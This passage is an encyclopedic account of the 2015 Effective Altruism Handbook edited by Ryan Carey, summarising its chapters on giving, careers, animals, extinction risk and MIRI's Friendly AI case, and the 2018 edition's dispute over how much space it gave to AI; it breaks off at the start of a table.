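# The 2015 Effective Altruism Handbook, edited by Ryan Carey

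## What the 2015 handbook was, who wrote it and what it argued

*The Effective Altruism Handbook* is a free collection of 24 short chapters on how to do as much good as possible with one's money and working life. Ryan Carey edited it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which began in Oxford in 2011, published it in April 2015 as an introduction for newcomers.

Effective altruism is both a project and a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2025), a later online work with the same title, calls it "an ongoing project to find the best ways to do good". A cause area is a broad problem that people may work on, such as global poverty or animal suffering. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently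 destroying humanity's long-term potential. Longtermists believe that making the distant future go better should be among people's most important moral aims. The 2015 handbook refers to "the far future" instead.

### How the book came about

Carey picked 17 essays and blog posts for the book, and seven organisations each added a letter about their own work. In *Announcing the effective altruism handbook* (2015), 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, said that the letters and the introduction were new and that everything else was freely available online. It credited CEA with "some assistance", which suggests that the selection was largely Carey's, though it came out of a lot of discussion. The most recent of the reprinted pieces was GiveWell's December 2014 list of recommended charities.

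Carey edited the handbook before he began working in AI safety. His curriculum vitae lists a medical degree from Monash University, finished in 2012, and a master's course in bioinformatics at Imperial College London in 2014–15. He had also written for 80,000 Hours, mostly in 2014 and mostly about what doctors and start-up founders earn, which matters to people who plan to donate their income. From 2016 he worked on AI safety, first at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he led the AI safety team from 2019 to 2022. In 2026 he was a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to MATS's profile *Ryan Carey*.

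Agata Sagan worked on a Polish translation. A group in Geneva published a French one in 2015, *Effective Altruism Le manuel francophone*, and added an eighth organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation. In October 2015 the *EA Newsletter* was still directing newcomers to the free handbook. But William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* had come out in July, and according to *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook*, it was the book people usually recommended first for a few years.

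The contents were as follows.

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| What is effective altruism? | Peter Singer, "The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle"; William MacAskill, "What is Effective Altruism?"; Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Scope Neglect"; Julia Wise, "Tradeoffs" |
| Charity evaluation | Scott Alexander, "Efficient Charity"; Dan Pallotta, "'Efficiency' Measures Miss the Point"; Holden Karnofsky, "How Not to Be a 'White in Shining Armor'"; Katja Grace, "Estimation Is the Best We Have"; Elie Hassenfeld, "Our Updated Top Charities" |
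| Career choice | MacAskill, "To Save the World, Don't Get a Job at a Charity"; Carl Shulman, "High Impact Science"; Ben Todd, "How to Assess the Impact of a Career" |
| Cause selection | GiveWell, "Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas"; Matt Wage, "The Haste Consideration"; Nick Beckstead, Singer and Wage, "Preventing Human Extinction"; Singer, "Speciesism"; Luke Muehlhauser, "Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism" |
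| Organisations | Letters from GiveWell (unsigned); Michelle Hutchinson for Giving What We Can; Charlie Bresler for The Life You Can Save; Todd for 80,000 Hours; Xiomara Kikauka for Charity Science; Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Jon Bockman for Animal Charity Evaluators |

The chapters are short, except for Hassenfeld's charity recommendations. Going by the table of contents, those fill 23 of the 135 numbered pages, and the next longest chapter fills nine.

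Singer, the philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, wrote the introduction with MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. They start by pointing out that a career lasts about 80,000 hours and the world has thousands of serious problems, so anyone who wants to help has to choose among them. The book's three middle parts discuss this choice as it applies to money, working time and causes. Singer and MacAskill also define effective altruism to include making altruism a significant part of one's life.

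### Giving, and why the sums matter

In the opening essay, Singer argues that people have a duty to help strangers in other countries. He asks his students to imagine walking to class past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would mean muddy clothes and a missed class. They all say they should save the child, even if other bystanders do nothing. Singer then asks whether it would matter if the child were in another country, in the same danger and just as easy to save. Nearly all of them agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference. He points out that they are already in this situation, because aid agencies can reach such children on their behalf. The students mostly raise practical objections about waste and corruption. Singer answers that even if a good part of a donation went astray, the rest would still save lives at little cost to the giver.

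Singer's argument is weakest on how little money it takes to save a life. He suggests that the price of a CD, a shirt or a night out can save more than one. Later in the handbook, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $3,300. At that rate, the price of a $15 CD covers less than half a percent of the cost of saving a life. The duty to give probably still holds, since many people in rich countries could find $3,300 and would spend it to save a child in front of them. But giving that much is a real sacrifice, which raises the question of how often a person has to make it.

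Wise, a social worker, has a practical answer to that. She used to weigh every purchase against what the money could do for a woman in Africa with a family to feed, and sometimes felt awful after buying something. She recommends doing this for a while and then stopping, because she writes that she "would break" if she did it all her life. She and her husband now decide once a year how much to give, an amount that had risen to half their income, and spend the rest without guilt.

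Yudkowsky's chapter describes another obstacle, people's weak sense of quantity. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The effect extends to human deaths. When another survey raised the risk from drinking water 600-fold, people offered only four times as much to remove it. According to Yudkowsky, the most widely accepted explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird and base their offer on that image. The questions were hypothetical, but the pattern appears in several studies. Yudkowsky concludes that people who want to help effectively have to do the arithmetic, because their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the numbers.

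Alexander, a blogger, applies this to many donors' rule of preferring charities with low overheads. Suppose one charity gives out mosquito nets, saves a life for every $500 it spends on them, and uses half its income for overheads. Another supplies drugs against diarrhoea at $5,000 a life and has no overheads. With $10,000, the net charity spends $5,000 on nets and saves ten lives, while the drug charity saves two. A donor who looks for low overheads therefore picks the charity that does a fifth as much good. Pallotta gives the real example of Physicians for Human Rights, which spent only 58 percent of its 1995 revenue on programmes and two years later was among the organisations behind the landmine campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize.

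Alexander's logic is sound, but his estimate of what it costs to save a life with nets is out of date. His $500 figure dates from 2010, while GiveWell's is $3,300, including transport and administration. With GiveWell's figure and Alexander's own price for diarrhoea drugs, $10,000 saves three lives with nets and two with the drugs. The handbook gives both figures for nets, on pages 27 and 84, without explaining the difference.

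Grace defends using estimates that change this much on the grounds that a person who refuses to estimate still has to choose. Believing that some other rule would do more good than following one's best estimate is itself an estimate, and a better one. Bad estimates are still bad, but critics of cost-benefit reasoning have to name a method that gets closer to the goal.

Hassenfeld's chapter illustrates careful estimating. GiveWell used GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, as its benchmark. It estimated that mosquito nets did five to ten times as much good per dollar, and the Deworm the World Initiative ten to twenty times as much. But of its four top charities, it thought GiveDirectly had the most direct and robust case and Deworm the World, which advises governments and does not treat children itself, had the weakest. Alexander writes that there is "only one best charity", but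 GiveWell recommended these four and listed four more as "standout" charities, partly because a charity can absorb only so much money and partly because donors may reasonably differ on how much uncertainty they will accept.

Nearly all of these charities work on health or nutrition. Karnofsky, who founded GiveWell with Hassenfeld, argues that foreigners understand health better than they understand education or economic growth, and that local people should lead on other problems. He does not claim that health is the most important problem poor countries have.

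### Animals

Singer's other solo chapter, an excerpt from *Animal Liberation*, extends the argument from strangers to other species. He argues that because people differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, the belief that all humans are equal must be a rule about how to treat them rather than a description of them. The rule is to give the same weight to the same interests, whoever has them. Singer quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people. If greater intelligence gives no human the right to use another human, Singer asks, how can it give humans the right to use animals? He calls the failure to apply the rule across species "speciesism", by analogy with racism.

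The rule does not require identical treatment. Children need to learn to read, while pigs may need only food, space and the company of other pigs. Singer grants that nobody can compare suffering between species precisely, but says precision is unnecessary. He argues that even if people spared animals only where this would hardly affect human interests, they would have to make radical changes to farming, diet and animal experiments.

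Bockman, writing for Animal Charity Evaluators, notes that farmers raise and slaughter almost 60 billion animals a year for food. The world's population was then 7.13 billion. That scale is a strong reason to look into the problem, but it is not enough to determine how much a chicken's suffering counts against a person's. Bockman also acknowledges that very little reliable research existed on which kinds of animal advocacy are effective. A donor in 2015 therefore had much firmer evidence for malaria nets than for anything in this field.

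### Careers

In the handbook, MacAskill advises people who want to save the world to consider working on Wall Street. He calls this earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. By his figures, a typical career in banking or investment pays over $10 million in total, and a career in a non-profit about $2.5 million. A banker who gives away half can pay the lifetime salaries of two charity workers and still live on twice what either of them earns.

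The case is stronger because someone else would otherwise fill either job. Charities have plenty of good applicants, so someone who takes a charity job adds only the difference between their own work and that of the next candidate. The next candidate for the banking job would probably have given little, since American households donate less than 5 percent of their income on average. MacAskill says his most important point is that some charities do far more good than others, and a donor can always switch to the best one. Providing one trained guide dog costs about $40,000. Curing someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, costs less than $25, so the same money cures 1,600 people.

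The calculations leave out tax, and MacAskill does not ask whether the work in finance does harm. The whole argument also depends on his claim that the charitable sector has enough people but too little money, which would stop being true wherever rich donors turned up faster than capable staff.

Shulman's chapter on science already points to work that money alone may not buy. He begins with Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat helped to end famine in South Asia. Someone else would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries, so Shulman counts only the years by which Borlaug brought them forward. He then applies this reasoning to malaria, which killed 781,000 people in 2009. Bringing its decline forward by a year would save that many lives, a day would save 2,139, and 40 seconds would save one. A researcher can then ask by how many seconds their career might bring that decline forward.

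The calculation holds if research shifts the whole decline earlier, so that each future year has the deaths the following year would have had. If a discovery only hastens the final stage, when few people are still dying, it saves far fewer lives. It is also hard to know how many seconds sooner any one scientist makes the decline happen. Shulman's best evidence comes from a panel on HIV, which estimated that raising annual vaccine research spending from $900 million to $1 billion would shorten a 20 to 30 year wait for a vaccine by about five months.

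Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives a more general method, comparing jobs by their immediate impact, the skills and connections they build, how well they suit the person, and how much they teach about other options. Earning to give is one of four goals in his list of promising careers, alongside building skills, direct work and advocacy. So 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had helped to start, was already taking a broader view than his essay when the handbook appeared.

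80,000 Hours has since moved further away from earning to give. In September 2026, the career list on its website began with nine paths focused on AI. Earning to give appeared under "Other top paths", alongside seven others, including journalism, biosecurity and founding new organisations. 80,000 Hours still recommends it, but no longer presents it as a striking alternative to charity work, as MacAskill did.

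### The haste consideration

Wage's chapter reaches the book's most surprising conclusion in only a page or two. His original post opened with a definition that the handbook version omits: anything one can use to do good is "vastly more valuable" the earlier one has it.

1. Most people, if they worked at it full time, could persuade one other person to become an effective altruist in less than two years. The recruit would be at least as good at improving the world as they are.
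2. In one possible world, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then do as much good as you can for the rest of your life.
3. In another, you spend those two years finding such a recruit, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. After that you do nothing more.
4. The recruit does at least as much good as you would have done, so the world with the recruit is at least as good as the other.
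5. Your next two years can therefore be worth as much as all the years that follow them.

Wage concludes that recruiting is a very good use of time, and that starting a career with several years of study and no altruism has a major downside.

The reasoning is valid. Call the good you would do after the first two years V. By stipulation, the recruit does at least V, so two years of recruiting are worth at least V. The only doubt is whether real people can find such recruits in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that you have an even chance of succeeding and half of the people you might persuade would have joined anyway. Two years of recruiting are then worth a quarter of V. That is far below what Wage needs to show that the next two years outweigh the rest of a life. It is still a good return on two years, which are only a twentieth of a forty-year career, so it supports the weaker claim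 that recruiting is often worthwhile.

The letters at the back of the handbook offer mixed evidence. Todd believed that 80,000 Hours had significantly changed the career plans of over 100 people for less than $200,000, or under $2,000 each. That is cheap, but a changed plan doesn't guarantee a career of good work. By 2015, members of Giving What We Can had pledged $386 million and given nearly $7 million. A gap is to be expected because the pledge runs until retirement, but most of the benefit still depended on members keeping their pledges.

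Wage's phrase "at least as effective as you" also contains a large assumption. He answers the objection that you might recruit ten people later on by saying that your recruit would by definition do something at least as good. So the recruit must match your recruiting too, as must the recruit's own recruits, and the movement has to keep growing. Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, treats the argument as a rate of return. If one person becomes two in two years, the return is about 41 percent a year, which no movement sustains for long.

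Tomasik shows what happens when growth levels off. In his example, a quantity grows from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on until it levels off at 50, and the total over 23 periods is 884. Starting one period further along raises the total to 933. The return looks like almost 100 percent in the early periods, but the gain over the whole history is 5.5 percent. He also applies Wage's reasoning to the past. If a movement had grown by 50 percent a year since 1975, one person's work in that year would be worth that of nearly 200,000 people in 2005, which is hard to believe of any ordinary activist.

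Haste matters more if there is a deadline. Tomasik's example is an advanced AI that locks in society's values while the movement is still growing fast. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defended the milder claim that building a movement can easily be the most important work at the start. Ord agreed that how much haste matters depends on where growth stops. If only four people in the world would ever be interested, it makes little difference whether someone persuades them early or late.

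Carey himself later rejected the argument. About nine years after Wage's post, he wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that no one in the movement seemed to believe it any more. Growth had fallen from over 50 percent a year around 2010 to around 10 percent in 2018–2020. His own recruiting had also declined, with the best results among close friends and much smaller ones later. He also complained that recruits tend to keep the priorities they arrived with when the movement's leaders change theirs.

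A reader objected to this last reason. Suppose a year of recruiting yields two years of other people's work, you later discover a cause ten times better, and only a quarter of your recruits follow you to it. You still have half a year of work on the better cause, worth five times the year you spent. Carey accepted the point and qualified his post, but he still thought recruitment was a poor way of dealing with uncertainty, since people change their minds so little. His rough advice to university students was to spend between a month and a year of full-time effort on recruiting. He thought the strongest students might do better to use the time preparing for a career in research or policy, the kind of long preparation that Wage had counted as a major drawback.

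## How the 2015 handbook treated human extinction and AI

Human extinction and AI take up 11 or 12 of the 2015 handbook's 135 numbered pages (8 to 9 percent), about half as many as GiveWell's charity recommendations. The essay "Preventing Human Extinction" fills seven pages (88–94), and the letter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fills three (127–129). A passage on the far future in Muehlhauser's survey of causes covers parts of two more (103–104). Only MIRI's letter discusses AI at any length.

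The subject has more weight in the part of the book on choosing a cause, where the extinction essay fills seven of 24 pages. MacAskill also names the long-term future of life on Earth as one of the three causes that effective altruists tend to think most important, along with global poverty and factory farming. But when he and Singer list the world's problems in the introduction, they mention poverty, ill health, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and war. To get started, they advise giving regularly to a charity that GiveWell recommends. In the afterword, Carey credits the movement with saving lives only in the developing world.

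### The case for preventing extinction

Beckstead, Singer and Wage first published their essay on a blog in August 2013. They begin by estimating about a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid big enough to cause extinction will hit the Earth this century. The other threats they list are engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies", and they don't mention AI.

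Their argument runs as follows.

1. To measure how bad a risk is, multiply the probability of the outcome by how bad the outcome would be. No sane person would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear meltdown.
2. People can probably lower the risk of extinction. Governments already track asteroids, watch for new diseases and keep smaller nuclear arsenals than they once did, and they could do all of this better.
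3. Extinction would probably mean painful deaths for billions of people, but the worst thing about it is that there would be no future generations.
4. Future generations matter as much as the present one, and there could be a vast number of them.
5. Even a very small reduction in the risk would therefore be very good.

The authors illustrate what would be lost in extinction with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which many scientists believe nearly wiped out humanity's ancestors. If it had, some 3,000 generations and 100 billion people would never have lived, and the authors think the suffering caused by the eruption would be trivial next to that loss. The example is vivid partly because every reader is one of the 100 billion. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can still reply that nobody would have missed out if Toba had killed everyone.

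By the handbook's figures, the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on how many future people are counted. Removing a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid kills all 7.13 billion people saves 7,130 lives on average. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,300 a life, saving that many with mosquito nets would cost about $24 million. Counting another 100 billion future people raises the average to about 107,000 lives, or $350 million worth of nets. According to the handbook, the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. At the average birth rate since the Toba eruption, 1.4 quadrillion people would be born in that time, and preventing the asteroid would be worth almost $5 trillion.

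The largest of these figures depends on humanity surviving every other risk once past the asteroid. If those risks add up to a steady 1 percent a century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more years, a hundred-thousandth of a billion. The billion-year figure makes sense only if the danger eventually falls to almost nothing. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such calculations also get population dynamics wrong, meaning how many people would live in the future, as he discusses in *David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical.

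The case for reducing a large risk does not need assumptions about future people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers, a mathematician who is unsure how worried to be, points out that reducing the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, counting only people alive now. Beckstead, Singer and Wage chose asteroids and left out AI, so their example depends heavily on their view of future people. Someone who rejects that view but thinks AI has a real chance of killing everyone would still have a strong reason to work on reducing that risk.

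The essay gives readers little help in deciding how to act. Its authors knew of no in-depth comparison of ways to reduce the risk, and recommended more research as a first step. GiveWell's letter describes a new branch, the Open Philanthropy Project, that was willing to fund work with very long time horizons but had no recommendations for donors yet.

### Is it a loss if happy people never exist?

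Beckstead, Singer and Wage spend two of their seven pages on the view that creating a person cannot benefit that person. They ask the reader to imagine a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will have several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving now would be bad for the child. If existence can be bad for a person but never good, every birth carries a risk of harm and no benefit to make up for it, so having children seems wrong. Arthur Schopenhauer and David Benatar accepted that conclusion, but Beckstead, Singer and Wage find it too strange and infer that existence can also be good for a person.

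Many people believe that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create someone, but that the prospect of a happy life is not a reason to create them. Philosophers call this view the asymmetry. It fits the common judgements that a couple who expect their child to be miserable should not conceive, and that a couple who could have a happy child but decide not to have done nothing wrong.

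A defender of the asymmetry could reply to the essay that children also benefit their parents and other people, which could outweigh a small risk to the child. They could also reply that a child's likely happiness can offset the risk of misery without giving anyone a reason to have the child. On this second view, people may have children but don't have to, and it is no loss if humanity dies out.

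The first reply does not help much with extinction. Suppose one future life in a thousand is miserable. Someone who counts that life but ignores the 999 happy ones must see a long future as an enormous harm, and extinction as a way to avoid it. The second reply avoids this result, but its defenders have to explain why happiness should count only when it offsets misery. The essay is therefore convincing against the strict asymmetry but much less so against the milder one.

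Even if creating happy people is good, it may be less good than saving people who already exist. Most people would readily agree that future generations matter as much as the present one when deciding whether to leave them polluted water, because those people will exist anyway. Whether they should exist is a different question, and the authors move quickly from one to the other. Still, their argument survives a heavy discount. If creating a happy life counted for only a thousandth as much as saving one, 1.4 quadrillion future lives would still outweigh everyone alive today by a factor of 200. To reject the argument, a critic has to give those lives no weight or doubt that so many people would ever live.

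Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like the essay's "further-loss views", because they count the loss of the future as well as the deaths. On "equivalence views", how bad extinction is depends only on how it happens. Singer later became less sure which view was right. In *Peter Singer*, a *New York Times* interview, Marchese (2024) asked him whether a happy life that never begins is as great a loss as one cut short. Singer called it "still an open question" and thought it could be reasonable to concentrate on the present, where people can be more confident of doing good. He did not appeal to the common feeling that people alive now come first, which he distrusts because humans evolved to deal with immediate problems.

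Beckstead, Singer and Wage write about human lives, but their multiplication applies equally to any being that can be happy. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Beckstead, Singer and Wage value knowledge and moral progress as well as happiness, but they never say why humans should be the ones to achieve them.

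### The four focus areas

Muehlhauser's survey lists the movement's four main areas in rough order of how large and visible they seemed: poverty reduction, "meta" effective altruism, the far future and animal suffering. The meta area covers work on the movement itself, such as career advice and research into where people should focus. He says many people work on several areas at once because they are unsure about both facts and values. He leaves out environmentalism because he knows of few effective altruists who chose it after looking closely at the other four.

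Muehlhauser's ranking comes from his post *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013), but the handbook's version has newer details. It mentions the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which began in 2014, among the groups that had recently joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in studying existential risk. It also omits the original's list of traits that effective altruists share, one of which was a willingness to make significant changes to one's life.

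Muehlhauser includes an objection from Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who then wrote the blog Rational Altruist. They argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, working on nearer goals such as reducing poverty might do more to secure that value than trying to reduce existential risk directly. The extinction essay raises the same possibility without settling it.

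In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer favored nearer goals and recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He wrote that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome if this is a decisive moment in history, and will have been worthwhile even if it isn't. He also feared that a goal as large as filling the galaxy could be used to excuse almost anything, as Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. The Prindle Institute (2022) made a similar argument about poverty, suggesting that people in more just societies may respond better to crises.

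One reader of Singer's column thought it extremely unlikely that poverty work reduces existential risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. That seems right as a general rule, since it would be a surprising coincidence if the best way to save children from malaria were also the best protection against an engineered virus. Reducing risk indirectly through poverty work was more attractive in 2015, when nobody could point to a direct project with well-measured effects. This approach works best if the main dangers are decades away, because a child who starts school today won't be able to help with a crisis for about 20 years.

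Karnofsky seems to have changed his view. Singer was responding to a blog post in which Karnofsky argued that people, or digital minds descended from them, had a good chance of beginning to populate the galaxy this century. Another reader believed Karnofsky had once held a view like Singer's and given it up.

### MIRI's case for Friendly AI

MIRI began in 2000 and is older than the effective altruism movement, which settled on its name only in 2011. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide research on existential risk into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, and the second out of longtermism and effective altruism. MIRI has its roots in the first wave, but in the handbook Muehlhauser, then its executive director, makes his case in the language of the second.

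He starts from the claim that future people vastly outnumber present ones, and that the long-run course of civilisation therefore matters most. He cites Beckstead's doctoral thesis and the handbook's own extinction essay in support. He then argues that smarter-than-human AI is the most powerful means people have of influencing that course. If they handle it well, the benefits could last for billions of years, and if they handle it badly, humanity could die out. He thinks the best response is research on "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for smarter-than-human AI designed to have a good effect on the world. He calls this research tractable, urgent and uncrowded.

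Muehlhauser's claim about the lever is the hardest to test. MacAskill later argued that the present is very unlikely to be an especially influential time. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of influence was ambiguous and criticised both of his arguments. But Muehlhauser's claim requires more than the present being influential. He writes that people's efforts to help most of the beings who will ever live must work largely through the technical design of the first self-improving AIs, and that failure there would make other efforts pointless. That follows if those first systems permanently determine the future. If many developers build advanced AI in stages and people can correct their mistakes, laws and institutions will also have a large effect.

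Muehlhauser reported that surveys of AI scientists and MIRI's own estimates pointed to smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner". He thought the mathematics might take several decades. In 2015, 2050 was 35 years away, so the research might just have been ready in time. MacAskill now expects much faster change. In *New podcast release Will MacAskill*, he tells Singer that AI will more likely than not bring enormous changes within five or ten years. He also thinks it more likely than not that AI will automate research and development. This is only one forecast, but if it is right, a research programme that needs several decades will finish too late. Muehlhauser had warned that AI might arrive "with surprising swiftness", which made the work more urgent but MIRI's slow theoretical approach less likely to succeed.

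Muehlhauser thought there were perhaps fewer than five full-time Friendly AI researchers in the world, but the field has grown since. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff were working on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Gowers reports that in 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, and then announced an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

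These figures cover a much wider range of work than Muehlhauser had in mind, including tests of existing language models. The closest match to MIRI's old programme is agent foundations, a theoretical field in which the organisations in the 2025 count had only about eight full-time people. That kind of research was still uncrowded ten years later, though by then perhaps because fewer people believed it would work.

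The handbook's claim about tractability has fared worst. In 2015 MIRI's researchers were studying how an AI could keep its original goals while rewriting its own code, how to give it desirable goals to begin with, and how to make sure that advanced AIs would cooperate. Muehlhauser wrote that they were making "clear conceptual progress". MIRI now writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It now calls the difficulty of making AI pursue the right goals the alignment problem, and it does not expect anyone to solve it before the leading companies succeed. The problem may still be solvable with more time, but a donor who gave in 2015 because a solution seemed within reach would have reason to be disappointed.

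In May 2026, MIRI wrote that catastrophe was the most likely result if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI 2026). Since changing its strategy in 2024, it has been telling policymakers and the public that the world needs to halt frontier AI development (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a version of this halt from MIRI's governance team. The agreement would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe applications. In the handbook, Muehlhauser said better global coordination would help but insisted that the core challenge was technical. MIRI now puts coordination first. Tsimerman also thinks a treaty to slow down AI would do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, at least in the short term.

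### The contributors who worked on AI

People with a professional interest in AI risk wrote much more of the handbook than its coverage of the subject suggests. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, Muehlhauser ran it and Shulman had been a research fellow there. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. Beckstead and Karnofsky later worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell's project, and Karnofsky was its co-chief executive by 2021. Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, describes Beckstead as a programme officer there whose grants included work on the dangers of AI and biotechnology.

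These six people wrote or co-wrote seven of the 24 chapters. Those seven fill 35 pages, about a quarter of the book, and are mostly about subjects other than extinction and AI. Karnofsky defends health aid, and Grace defends cost-benefit estimates. Shulman, writing about high-impact science, lists computer science among promising fields but takes his examples from wheat, malaria and HIV. Yudkowsky's chapter on people's weak sense of numbers comes partly from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. It still includes his remark that a risk of 100 million deaths does not strike people as ten times worse than a risk of 10 million, but its main example is migrating birds in oil ponds.

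## The 2018 edition and the dispute over its emphasis on AI

On 2 May 2018, CEA released a second edition of the handbook, a free 168-page e-book with largely new contents. Max Dalton, then CEA's content specialist, and Stefan Schubert edited it. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Dalton (2018) wrote that the movement had changed and learnt a lot in three years, and that comparing the two books was a good way to see its intellectual progress. He had consulted Carey before replacing the old edition. CEA decided against printing the new one because Dalton worried that handing out or selling what was still a collection of talks and articles might damage effective altruism's brand.

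The announcement recommended the book both to newcomers and to people who already knew the ideas. In the discussion below it, Dalton described a narrower audience of people who had already shown some interest, perhaps after talking to a friend or hearing a podcast. He thought MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* was probably still a better introduction to the core principles. The intended audience matters because newcomers would be less able than experienced readers to recognise CEA's own priorities in the selection, and would probably assume that everyone shared them.

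### What the new edition contained

Most of the pieces began as conference talks, according to the *Effective Altruism Handbook* (Dalton and Schubert, 2018). The book opened with a general introduction, Alexander's "Efficient Charity", and "Prospecting for Gold", a talk by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. He compares looking for the best ways to do good to searching for gold, where a few places hold far more than the rest. Beckstead, who had co-written the 2015 chapter on extinction, argues in "A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument" that people who care about the far future should look for ways to improve its course as well as to prevent extinction.

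The chapters on causes included one profile each of the long-term future, animal welfare, and global health and development. The edition also had three articles on AI, including Cotton-Barratt's "What Does (and Doesn't) AI Mean for Effective Altruism?", and material on biosecurity and working in government. One reader liked the government article but found it too specific to the United States to be much use elsewhere.

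The 2018 edition dropped the 2015 book's part on choosing a career. Dalton said that the handbook was about causes and that he would direct readers to 80,000 Hours for career advice. The new edition also left out Grace's defence of estimates and Karnofsky's essay on foreign aid. One reader missed them because they answered objections that newcomers often raise, and Dalton said he might add a section on criticisms.

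The 2018 edition kept "Efficient Charity" with its old prices. In 2019 Michael Chen, who had read the opening chapters, noted that the handbook dated the essay to 2013, though Alexander wrote it in 2010. A note at the top referred readers to GiveWell for current figures, but Chen feared that people who didn't look them up would think $5,000 was a lot to pay to save a life. His worry was reasonable, since $5,000 is not far above GiveWell's estimate for mosquito nets in the 2015 handbook.

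### The complaint

The first comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, were mostly about typing errors and broken links. Readers on Facebook were much more critical of the contents. One Forum user had been disappointed from the start but had not wanted to "rock the boat". On 4 May, this user summed up the complaint by posting that AI took up 45.7 percent of the pages on causes.

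The figure covers only the part of the book about causes, so AI's share of all 168 pages was lower. The critic also "didn't count" the animal and poverty articles, which probably means that the far-future passages in them did not count towards AI's share. If the critic left the two articles out of the total as well, AI's share of all the cause pages was below 45.7 percent. Either way, AI was much more prominent than in 2015.

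The critic compared this with the movement's own survey, in which 16 percent of respondents named AI as their top cause. Among respondents who worked full-time for non-profits, the figures were 11 percent for AI, 44 percent for poverty and 6 percent for animal welfare. AI's share of the cause pages was almost three times its share of the survey. The comparison is rough, because someone who puts poverty first may still want to read about AI, and a difficult subject may need more room. Still, a newcomer who judged members' priorities by the number of pages would have been badly wrong.

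Catherine Low, another critic, pointed out that the animal and poverty articles each spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose the cause, many of them about the far future. Jess Whittlestone had written the animal profile, *Animal welfare* (Whittlestone, 2017), for CEA's website in November 2017. Its summary introduces reasons why a reader "might, and might not" want to work on the cause. A later version of the poverty profile, on the Effective Altruism website, has the same structure. It recommends the cause to people who doubt that anyone can influence the long-term future, who think animal suffering matters less than human wellbeing, or who want strong evidence.

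All of that is fair as philosophy, but it presents poverty as the choice for people who have rejected the alternatives. Singer's drowning child argument doesn't depend on any view about the far future, and someone who believes AI is the greater danger can still think that saving a child is among the best uses of $3,300.

The change in causes also affected what readers could do after finishing the book, because a reader persuaded by the AI articles had no first step as simple as giving to a charity that GiveWell recommended. One Forum user thought the change confirmed that there were two types of effective altruism. In global health and farm animal welfare, the evidence is fairly direct, charity evaluators can compare organisations, and anyone with money to spare can help. The evidence in AI and biosecurity is more speculative, and the work often requires specific skills or graduate study.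 Others replied that poverty and animal welfare also differ from each other, for instance in the quality of their evidence.

In June 2018, a Goodreads reviewer who was "fairly convinced" that people should worry about AI safety wrote that the book had a little too much on the far future but was otherwise a great collection.

### Whose priorities?

The best defence of the balance came from a commenter who thought the survey covered the wrong people. The commenter listed 17 organisations that had recently posted updates in the movement's newsletter, counted their staff, and assigned each organisation to its main cause.

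| Main cause | Organisations and staff | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
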